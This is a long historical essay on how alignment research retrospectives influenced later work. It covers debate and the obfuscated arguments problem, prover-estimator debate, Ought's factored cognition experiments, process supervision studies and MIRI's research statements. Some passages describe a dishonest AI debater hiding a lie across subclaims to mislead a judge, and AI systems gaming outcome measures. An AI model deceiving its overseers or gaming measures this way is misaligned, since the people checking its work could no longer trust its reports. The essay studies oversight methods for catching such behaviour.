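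Small errors in many such probabilities could add up, so the guarantee depends on how sensitive the final answer is to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured this sensitivity with a number *K*. If no probability changes by more than some amount, the chance of a given final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so the method saves little work when the answer is very sensitive to every step.

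This approach avoids obfuscated arguments, but it gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, that nobody would need to write out the full argument. A reader commenting on the 2020 report had suggested something very similar, in which both sides would write detailed cases and quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work, and was close to how one would run a debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged the same limit. They ended by citing the 2020 report for the obfuscated argument problem and asking whether some intermediate method could handle longer arguments while keeping the honest side's task manageable.

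Brown-Cohen and Irving took up that question in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps that the AI systems understand, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check, for a million in total. If the opponent could pick one of the original steps and have only that one expanded, the system making the argument would write out only 2,000 steps.

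The saving disappears if the opponent doesn't know which step to pick. Brown-Cohen and Irving used the factoring example from the 2020 report to show that a dishonest system can create this situation with little computation. They then tried a way to expose such a system. If it claims to know that a huge number has no factors in some range, its opponent can multiply two secret primes to make a new number of the same kind and ask a fresh copy of the system the same question. Because the opponent already knows the answer, it can detect a false one.

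This works only when the opponent can make up new problems, with known answers, that look just like the original. Brown-Cohen and Irving found realistic-looking cases where the opponent can't do this, including a puzzle based on a cryptographic function, so the remedy was partial at best. In the comments, a reader was promised a different protocol with better properties.

### Prover-estimator debate

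That protocol appeared in June 2025. In prover-estimator debate, the honest side only has to give sensible odds on where the error might be, rather than find it as in the original form of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the system that makes the argument "Alice" and the one that estimates probabilities "Bob". In the version they published in July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is more likely the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
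2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The rules compare Bob's new probabilities with his old one. If he gave the claim a 90% chance but his new numbers imply 60%, Alice gains on average if she called his estimate too high and loses if she called it too low. Bob's score moves the opposite way.
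5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round repeats the process with larger rewards. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new numbers.

Bob can now answer the false claim that defeated the honest debater earlier. He says that one of the four subclaims is false and gives each a 25% chance of being the false one, which is consistent with his view that the whole claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and splits it again, and Bob gives each new part a one in 16 chance of being false. After five rounds, he gives the remaining step about a one in 1,024 chance of being false. The judge will almost certainly find the step correct, but Bob was off by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing.

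If Alice is right and Bob is lying, Bob must eventually either return to the truth and contradict himself, or face the human judgement. Because the rewards grow, what Alice wins then outweighs anything she lost before. But Bob can spread his lie across the subclaims. If all four must hold for the claim to be true, he can call a true claim false while giving each subclaim a 75% chance of being true, which is exactly what he would say about an obfuscated argument.

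Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that Alice can find a stable argument. They measure stability with a number *ρ* (rho). An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most *ρε*. If a conclusion rests on four true subclaims and requires all of them, *ρ* is 4. If it would still hold with any one of them false, *ρ* is 2. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The majority would still support it if up to a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless. In this example, *ρ* is 4 however many studies there are.

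Stability can reduce the search that made obfuscated arguments hard to expose. With *b* subclaims per round and *d* rounds, developers guessing at random would need to run about *b*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to catch the error. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> debates to give a useful training signal. For five rounds of four subclaims, random guessing takes about 1,024 debates. Prover-estimator debate takes about as many if every subclaim must hold, because *ρ* is then 4, but about 32 if *ρ* is 2.

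The main theorem gives two guarantees. First, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> on almost all questions, whatever Bob does. Second, for any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. An Alice who is right 90% of the time therefore gets at most about 90% of what an honest one could count on. A correct answer that rests on an unstable argument will lose, but the second guarantee still holds, so debate does not reward false answers.

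One practical obstacle is that, in the proof, Bob's size relative to Alice's grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. Another is that the proof shows only that a good Bob exists. It builds him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and working out the truth would take an impossible amount of computing. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

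The 2025 version also contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, complexity theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the 2026 version.

### Barnes's reply

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum. They said it was unresolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and credited Barnes's original report with raising the need for stability.

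Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The 2026 version kept the title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

Irving agreed with Barnes. Jacob Pfau, who worked with him at UK AISI, pressed her to explain, because he thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly. Barnes answered that the protocol did not solve the examples in her report. She said she had always seen the difficulty as telling good long arguments from bad ones, and that one could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

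Pfau and Barnes probably had different readers in mind. Readers who believed that obfuscated arguments would let dishonest systems win have good reason to be reassured, at least in theory. Barnes worried that debate would be safe but would reject too many true answers. Readers who shared that worry have learned mainly that stability is one condition under which debate can avoid this problem. How much that helps depends on how often honest arguments are stable.

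Barnes thought the problem might be manageable if obfuscated arguments were hard to construct in practice, or if honest debaters could usually find compact and stable arguments. She allowed that the debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that recognises when the debaters understand a subject well enough to spot a flaw if there were one. That would allow debaters to use some long arguments that are fragile but sound, such as a proof that a number is not prime.

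Irving wrote that studies of this kind of supervision since 2020, with or without debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little detailed empirical work had followed as a result. Barnes suggested that this was because researchers who only want to show that a method beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred to have well-trained judges engage deeply with a question, and to check whether they reached the right answer very reliably. Irving said he had recently told Pfau that this set Barnes's experiments apart from some of their successors.

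Irving's remark is strong evidence that the report had limited influence. Barnes and Christiano had described a failure that arose when people debated physics at length. More than four years later, Irving, a leading researcher on debate, knew of no adequate follow-up. Other groups had run debate experiments, but few seem to have redesigned them to look for this failure.

### The Alignment Project

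In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, the grant fund that later grew to £27 million. Its guide for applicants included UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which contains ten open problems about debate protocols. Several follow directly from prover-estimator debate. UK AISI asked whether anyone could reduce Bob's size, or find natural assumptions under which a computer could construct him in reasonable time. It also asked for a better definition of stability, and for a protocol that lets debaters answer each other's points, as in the original proposal, without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

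UK AISI also asked how a judge could tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and on which topics truly independent evidence is common. An argument is more likely to be stable if several independent facts support its conclusion, but an AI system might offer ten pieces of evidence that all rest on the same mistaken source. Barnes's questions about stable arguments had thus become topics that scientists could request funding to study.

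UK AISI used the 2020 report. The forum version of its complexity theory questions links to the report, as do its pages on four other research areas, including cognitive science and game theory. Barnes and Christiano's work is also among the earlier research that UK AISI recommends to applicants. But UK AISI, whose chief scientist was Irving, said that some subjects, such as debate, had more detailed questions largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them.

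The fund might still have brought the problem to people who would never have read an alignment forum. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a post on a mathematical software forum, Irving (2025) wrote that a core aim was to bring in more experts on complexity theory and other fields, including people new to safety. According to DSIT's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund's advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on interactive proofs the 2023 paper drew on, and Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's current chief executive.

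UK AISI announced the first 60 awards in early 2026, after shortlisting 101 proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the grants at between £50,000 and £1 million each. UK AISI described three of them in detail:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems.
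- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that its fellows Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang were among four researchers in Canada to receive support for work on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure.

Of the three examples, LawZero's project is the most similar to debate, because one part of the system checks another's claims. UK AISI said the project aimed to make reasoning more transparent, and did not connect it with obfuscated arguments. UK AISI chose the examples to show the fund's range, so other awards may well relate more directly to debate. But the three it highlighted provide no evidence that the 2020 report changed who received money. UK AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme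 that year.

Irving has since left to found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory, with Pfau and other researchers. Resolution lists debate within one of five areas it is excited about. The grant described in its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) funds a whole portfolio of research, so it is weak evidence of any one report's importance.

### An old problem for the same people

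*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists Irving as one of four main researchers on OpenAI's debate work in the second half of 2019. Barnes and Christiano thanked him for comments on the 2020 draft. They wrote that he and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, and that they had added only the observation that people could often create the problem in ordinary debates, in ways that seemed hard to distinguish from honest play.

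Irving then co-wrote the 2023 paper, the 2024 post and the 2025 protocol. He would have known about obfuscated arguments even if Barnes and Christiano had not published their report, and he could have explained the problem to Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras at Google DeepMind. He was also committed to debate before the experiments began. The report therefore did not redirect him, and there is no sign that it led his co-authors to the subject independently of him.

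The report did give later researchers evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that obfuscation is more than a theoretical concern because it "emerged naturally" in Barnes's experiments, and that some debates may tend towards it. This was the only finding that Barnes and Christiano had claimed as new. The later researchers also took their name for the problem and their factoring example from the report, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues thanked Barnes for probing the stability assumption. This is the clearest case so far of later work taking up a specific problem from a retrospective, although some of the people who took it up had also been among the first to raise it.

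Publication mattered more for outsiders, because it gave them a public account of a problem that a small circle already knew about. When Barnes and Christiano mentioned the earlier discussion, they linked to a Google document that a reader said appeared to be private. About 60 forum posts and comments now link to the report, compared with 11 posts for Redwood's retrospective, although the report was published almost two years earlier.

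*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by another group of theorists, develops methods that need only one AI system to convince the judge. It cites the 2020 report and the prover-estimator paper for the obfuscated arguments problem, as a limitation of debate. The citation comes in a survey of related work, and the paper does not say there that the problem was the group's reason for developing these methods. Chen, Li and Xun were correcting a theorem that had already been published, so they could have started from that rather than from the report.

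If the report persuaded anyone to give up a line of work, it was most likely iterated amplification, which Barnes and Christiano thought had the same weakness. One reader later asked in a comment on the report whether this was the main reason that interest in amplification had declined so much over three years, but got no substantive answer.

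## Ought's factored cognition experiments and its move to a product

Iterated amplification depends on factored cognition, which means splitting hard questions into pieces. In 2018 and 2019, Ought tested whether this works, using human participants because language models were still too weak. The results were mostly discouraging. Ought then turned to building software, and it seems never to have published a full retrospective. Other groups have cited Ought's ideas far more than its failed experiments.

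### Programming in ten-minute turns

In factored cognition, each piece of a problem must make sense to someone who has never seen the whole. This is stricter than ordinary teamwork, where an engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows that it is for a car. The approach is attractive because ten minutes of a person's work is much easier to record than ten years of it. Developers could train an AI system to imitate the ten minutes and then combine many copies of it to do the longer job.

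*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) described an early test that ran from September to November 2018. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood. The 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each player worked for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

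The players worked for a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. The longest chain had 41 players, who made good progress but never fixed a single faulty line of code. The answer to another problem was off by one part in a hundred million. One participant later recalled being handed ten pages of notes and having no time left after reading them. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

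Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players on these problems. They had not compared the two rigorously, and most volunteers had played only a few times. When a reader asked what the experiment showed about factored cognition, Goldhaber answered that they could not conclude much, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the poor results.

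### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from having participants solve problems in pieces to having them check experts' work in pieces. The new task is closer to supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. By October, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week.

Ought (2020) reported the main experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted the main claim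 only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 claims, 24 of which were true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the best scoring rule accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and sorted 69% of all the claims correctly.

However, Ought had chosen that rule after seeing the data. The rule took roughly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step, and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and the method was right 55% of the time, which is barely better than rejecting everything. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

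The experiment also did not show that breaking an argument into more pieces helps. When the experts attached quotations to the main claim, without subclaims, the best rule was right 65% of the time. Ought could not tell whether the difference from 69% was real, and some judges of the longer arguments had also seen more text.

Some mistakes came from the rules of the experiment. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included "rich kids" and "slumming brats", the reviewer's terms for immature adults. The evidence of their age was scattered through the review, but the second expert could quote only 200 characters. In other cases the flaw was a gap in the reasoning, which the expert could not show with a quotation.

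Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. It also warned that its own staff had written the claims and arguments, and that some participants had judged several steps of the same argument. It proposed letting critics write rebuttals in their own words, using larger trees, and perhaps starting with something simpler, such as arithmetic. These details would help another group design a similar experiment, but not decide whether it is worth running.

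### From experiments to Elicit

Ought published these proposals in January 2020 as groundwork for further experiments, but it later wrote that it had finished its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019. Barnes and Christiano published their report on obfuscated arguments a year after that work ended, so the report can't explain the decision to end it. Barnes had commented on a draft of Ought's write-up, and OpenAI staff had played the relay game, so the two groups could easily have exchanged impressions earlier.

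Ought's next project was Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. LessWrong's *Ought*, an index of forum posts by and about the organisation, lists an announcement of this work on 9 November 2020. By 16 December Ought was looking for testers for a research assistant built on GPT-3. It kept the name Elicit for the assistant, which helps researchers find and summarise papers. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, staff explained that forecasters usually struggled with the research behind a forecast rather than with a lack of forecasting software. By then, about 10,000 people a month were using Elicit.

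The index covers 2018 to 2022 and includes progress reports, product announcements and essays, but no retrospective on the experiments as a whole. Staff came closest to one in the August 2022 session, when they explained why Ought was building a product. They wrote that choosing a task for the early experiments, such as splitting up reasoning about essays, exam questions or film reviews, had been about as hard as choosing a method to test. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also seemed unlikely to hold up in real use. With a product, Ought could choose tasks that its users needed done.

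This lesson is useful, and Ought's staff suspected that many alignment researchers underrated the problem. But they shared the lesson two and a half years after the experiments ended, in one paragraph of a long session that was mostly about Elicit. To get the whole story, an outsider would also have had to find the progress updates, the write-up of the film reviews, and the relay post, which came out almost two years after the games.

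Before the session, an EA Forum commenter wrote that Ought had won early endorsements for testing Christiano's ideas and had since moved to Elicit, which seemed "really cool" but not much like alignment work. The commenter asked someone to make the case for it.

One of Ought's founders replied with two arguments. The first was that training an AI system on small tasks that people understand may be safer than training it only on its final results, provided it works as well. Elicit was a test of this. To determine whether a study was double-blind, for example, it might first find the paragraphs that mention a placebo, then check whether the participants knew which treatment they had received. The founder saw this as a natural continuation of the human experiments, now that language models could do the work. The second argument was that society would handle advanced AI better if AI helped with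 research and policy as much as with persuasion or selling things. Ought explained its reasoning at greater length in an April 2022 EA Forum post.

The first argument ties Elicit to the earlier research, but it holds only as long as Elicit works by splitting up tasks. Ought's staff acknowledged that a bigger model might be the best solution to some product problems, and said they sometimes worried about splitting up tasks too readily. The founder's reply also helps explain the missing retrospective, since people who think they are continuing a project have little reason to write about how it ended.

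### A critic who had already made up his mind

The harshest public criticism of the experiments came from outside Ought in August 2022, when John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published a deliberately one-sided attack on all proposals that rely on splitting up problems. He compared them to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that companies divide up intellectual work badly, as anyone who has worked in one knows, even though they have every incentive to do it well and even when everybody has good intentions. For example, a business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law.

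The only Ought result Wentworth used was the relay experiment. A participant had told him that players spent their turns catching up and repeating work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official write-up. Goldhaber and Evans do describe cluttered notes and lost time, but they also describe a problem that players solved by quickly building on one another's work, and they declined to draw his general conclusion. He did not discuss the film-review experiment, which was a better test of supervision but much less visible. LessWrong lists one comment on the forum post about it and 26 on the relay post.

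Ought's results did not change Wentworth's mind. He wrote that he had thought the approach hopeless since 2019, when Christiano told him about it and about an upcoming Ought experiment. The relay games had ended the previous November, so he may have confused two experiments. Under this report's definitions, his use of the relay result counts as a mention because he treated it as confirming a view he already held.

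The result didn't change the other side's view either. Rohin Shah replied that he too had expected the relay to go badly, and quoted a comment he had written before anyone played. In it, he predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long as one person would need, because explaining things to others is difficult. He was still fairly hopeful about AI systems, because identical copies would have less reason to play office politics, and developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. Since both a critic and a supporter had expected the experiment to fail, its result could hardly settle their disagreement.

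Wentworth suggested that Christiano had changed course. He recalled asking Christiano what the fallback would be when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano answering that it was more foundational research. Three years later, Wentworth wrote, Christiano had basically moved on to that. If so, the experiments may have redirected his research, but the evidence is second-hand, and by then the flaw in debate had also given Christiano a reason to doubt iterated amplification.

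Wentworth was also worried that news of Ought's experiment had not spread. New researchers were joining the field faster than anyone could run experiments, and many of them took an introductory course with a section on splitting up problems. As far as he knew, the course did not mention the experiment.

### Rewarding the steps

Ought's ideas spread more widely than its results. In Ought's *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun distinguished between rewarding an AI system for good results and checking that each step of its work makes sense. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by when they built the James Webb Space Telescope, for example, so their confidence that it would work came from understanding its parts and deployment plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that checking steps would help with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where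 results come too late to learn from, and would give an AI system less reason to game its developers' chosen measure of success. They wrote that the main problem to solve was still factored cognition, but did not discuss what had happened when Ought tried it with people.

A few months later, in the August session, someone asked whether anyone else was still working on factored cognition. Ought named Sam Bowman, then at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. Uesato and Bowman soon co-wrote papers on closely related subjects. Gray did not co-write either paper, or OpenAI's study of the same question.

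*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school arithmetic. A model that learned from full written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and one rewarded only for correct answers got 23.5% wrong. But when the answer was right, the second model's reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the first. In one case, the second model stated that there are "2 days in a day" when working out how many masks a man needs for two days.

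Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried the same comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a second model that scores solutions. The solutions this model picked from many attempts at each problem were right 78% of the time. It beat a model trained only on whether the final answers were correct, including on recent science and mathematics exam questions, where it scored 73% against 64%.

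Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind cited Ought's post as an earlier source for the distinction between process and outcomes. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI cited it once, for the claim that supervising steps is inherently safer. Neither group cited any of Ought's experiments. The OpenAI researchers gave a different reason for their study. DeepMind had found little difference in final answers, and they wanted to see whether more data and a better model would change that.

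Both studies also let the people who labelled the steps see the problem and the worked solution, so they never had to work without context, which had caused Ought's participants so much trouble. A group might have chosen this design after reading about the film reviews, but neither paper gives that as a reason. Working through a solution from the start is also the obvious way to check mathematics.

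Even the influence of Ought's ideas is smaller than the citations suggest. Stuhlmüller and Byun thanked Uesato for discussions and for comments on a draft, so he knew the argument before they published it and may have helped to shape it. They also thanked Christiano. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a forum post examining the idea, reports that Holden Karnofsky cited Ought's post in his own proposal but said he had got the idea mainly from Christiano. Christiano is therefore a likely common source for both Ought's post and the work that cites it.

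The same post contains an objection similar to Wentworth's. If developers allow an AI system only a little hidden reasoning between the steps they check, the system may be safe but probably won't be able to solve very difficult problems.

### Splitting questions with language models

Bowman, who had by then joined Anthropic, co-authored the later paper closest to Ought's original experiments, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). In one of its methods, called factored decomposition, a language model divides a question into subquestions, answers each in a separate conversation and then combines the answers. This method averaged 81.8% on four sets of questions, compared with 86.0% when the model reasoned through the whole question in one go.

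In return, the written reasoning more accurately reflected how the model reached its answer. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the model changed its answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Misleading hints in the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points rather than 11.3. When the model answers a subquestion separately, it doesn't see the hint, so the hint can't influence that answer.

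Radhakrishnan and colleagues had therefore found a use for limited context that Ought's experiments had not tested. The motive they gave was recent evidence that a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer, not anything Ought had reported. They did run into one of the relay players' difficulties, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. They had to add examples to its instructions to correct this.

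By 2026, supervising steps was a standard technique for training models to reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, uses OpenAI's paper as its example of the method. But one of Ought's arguments for it now looks weaker in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Ought expected AI systems to game measures of their results. *VeriGate* (2026) describes automatically checked answers as hard to game, and warns that a model trained to score steps can be biased and exploitable. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no labels for steps. It rewards a model only for correctly judging whether a final answer is right, and the model learns to check the intermediate steps. Ought was mainly concerned with forecasting, policy and other work in which nobody can check the answer in time, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence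 about whether its approach would succeed there.

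## MIRI's statements that its research had not worked

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed", but it withheld most of the details. Ought, by contrast, published the details of its experiments without an overall verdict on them. In 2024, MIRI made policy and communications its main focus, and then parted ways with its agent foundations team. Forum users discussed MIRI's statements at length, and some worried about their effect on the field, but it is hard to find anyone outside MIRI who cited them as a reason for dropping a line of research.

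### Agent foundations and the directions begun in 2017

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. A chess program is separate from the board and can represent the whole position, but an AI system that acts in the world is part of what it has to predict and is too small to hold a complete model of its surroundings. It may also have to predict itself, for example when deciding whether to rewrite its own code. MIRI published its first agenda on such problems in 2014. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists five problem areas, including how to model a large physical environment that has no sharp boundary with the agent.

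In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that at ten he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He thought people were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. One of his examples of progress was logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He valued it because MIRI could not have written down any such theory a few years earlier, though he did not expect engineers to use it.

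MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The ideas came from Soares, his colleague Benya Fallenstein and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, which gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent can produce very capable systems, but even their developers struggle to understand how they work. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Its staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language suited to abstract mathematical thinking. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers could help with the new work. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new work to fail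 soon.

The two programmes were separate but had the same purpose, which made it easy for outsiders to confuse them later. Soares described the new work as tackling the same sort of problem from new angles, and warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like it either.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that a better theory of how to build safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He pointed out that probability theory was central to discovering the methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, even though it can't do this on its own. MIRI's researchers also said they thought more freely when they didn't have to decide in advance whether an idea was safe to share.

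Soares expected this policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and to prevent researchers elsewhere from benefiting from MIRI's insights as they arose. He was "not presently very worried" about the last of these drawbacks, which matters most for whether other groups could learn from MIRI.

### The December 2020 update

A year before the update, MIRI was still expanding. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years, would soon have a team of 20, and hoped to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares wrote that progress had been steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some "reasonably soon".

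In December 2020, MIRI published an update by Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, with a long statement from Soares (MIRI 2020). Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the 2017 research directions to keep focusing on them. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had executed the project badly, the problem was inherently too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

If MIRI's theory was wrong, other groups should avoid it, but if MIRI had executed it badly, a different team might reasonably try again. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, and some staff were trying to rescue the work. Others were leaving or exploring something new. Soares also wrote that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive. A reader who expected human-level AI decades later could have accepted everything else he wrote and still wanted the project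 to continue.

Bourgon and Soares did not describe any program MIRI had built, test it had run or obstacle it had met. Redwood's readers, by contrast, could see the exact sentence that fooled its classifier. Someone who wanted to design an alternative to gradient descent in 2021 could learn from MIRI only that some capable people had spent about three years on the problem and lost hope. This might be a reason not to start, but it would not help someone who did start to avoid the same mistakes.

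MIRI could say more about the Visible Thoughts Project, which it had conducted in public and which had paid writers to produce a data set for alignment research. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* explained why the project was closing. MIRI had hoped that a bounty of more than $1 million would attract someone who could build an organisation to do the work, but this didn't happen, and after two and a half years the field had moved on. A group considering a similar bounty could learn from this.

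Outsiders noticed the lack of detail. One forum user who tried to list MIRI's research agendas could say only that one of them was private and involved Haskell programmers. In *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, another user complained that nobody could check MIRI's failures or learn from them, and suspected that people were keeping unusual ideas to themselves because they imagined MIRI had already tried them in secret. This was only a guess, but a plausible one. If it is right, leaving the failures unexplained may have done more harm than explaining them would have, by discouraging research on approaches MIRI had never tried.

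Bourgon did not say directly whether agent foundations would continue. He wrote that MIRI had been running many other research programmes alongside the 2017 directions, and he highlighted two public results. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without taking the boundary between agent and environment for granted. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities an agent can consider. Specialists would have recognised both as agent foundations, but other readers would have found this hard to tell, because the term appeared only in a comment by the MIRI researcher Abram Demski on one of his own essays.

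Many people probably read only a summary. The short version MIRI posted on a forum opened with Soares's words about failure and then listed the two results, without explaining that the results belonged to a different programme. MIRI used milder language in its newsletter, where it wrote that it had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling back "these research directions", and linked to the 2018 description.

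### A misreading and its correction

In a later forum thread, a reader took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Someone else replied that MIRI had dropped a secret attempt to develop a different kind of AI and was still pursuing agent foundations. The first reader, unconvinced, quoted MIRI's remarks about regrouping and perhaps committing to an entirely new approach, which sounded to them as though most of MIRI's effort would no longer go to anything like its pre-2017 research.

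A MIRI employee then confirmed that MIRI was scaling back only the newer work. The original reader explained that they had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any research into what agency is, while the employee had used it for the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda and its successor. The disagreement was therefore partly about what the term meant, but a student choosing a research topic could easily have missed the distinction.

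Nobody in the thread mentioned changing plans, so this misreading had no known effect. It came to light because the reader stated it in public and someone from MIRI happened to reply. If a student misread the update in the same way and chose another subject without telling anyone, they would have been influenced by something MIRI had not said. Such cases would be almost impossible to find.

The correction was accurate about the 2020 update, but it may have made agent foundations sound more secure at MIRI than it was. An employee later wrote that MIRI as a whole had shifted its focus away from the agenda years before. Individual researchers continued with it, but MIRI's leaders did not think any research direction was promising enough for the whole organisation to commit to. The reader was therefore roughly right about how much hope the leaders had, despite being wrong about what MIRI had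 stopped.

### The change of strategy in 2024

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, set out a new strategy. MIRI (2024) thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would now mainly try to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans and communicate its reasons to a wide audience, with research as its third priority.

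Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been surprisingly receptive to warnings. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had opened by asking guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

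Bourgon's announcement was mostly about strategy, with a short history of MIRI's research. He acknowledged that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. He wrote that MIRI had supported agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, but he did not assess what that work had achieved. He also promised to continue MIRI's alignment research and expand the research team. One colleague argued in a dissenting footnote that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help in developing safety standards.

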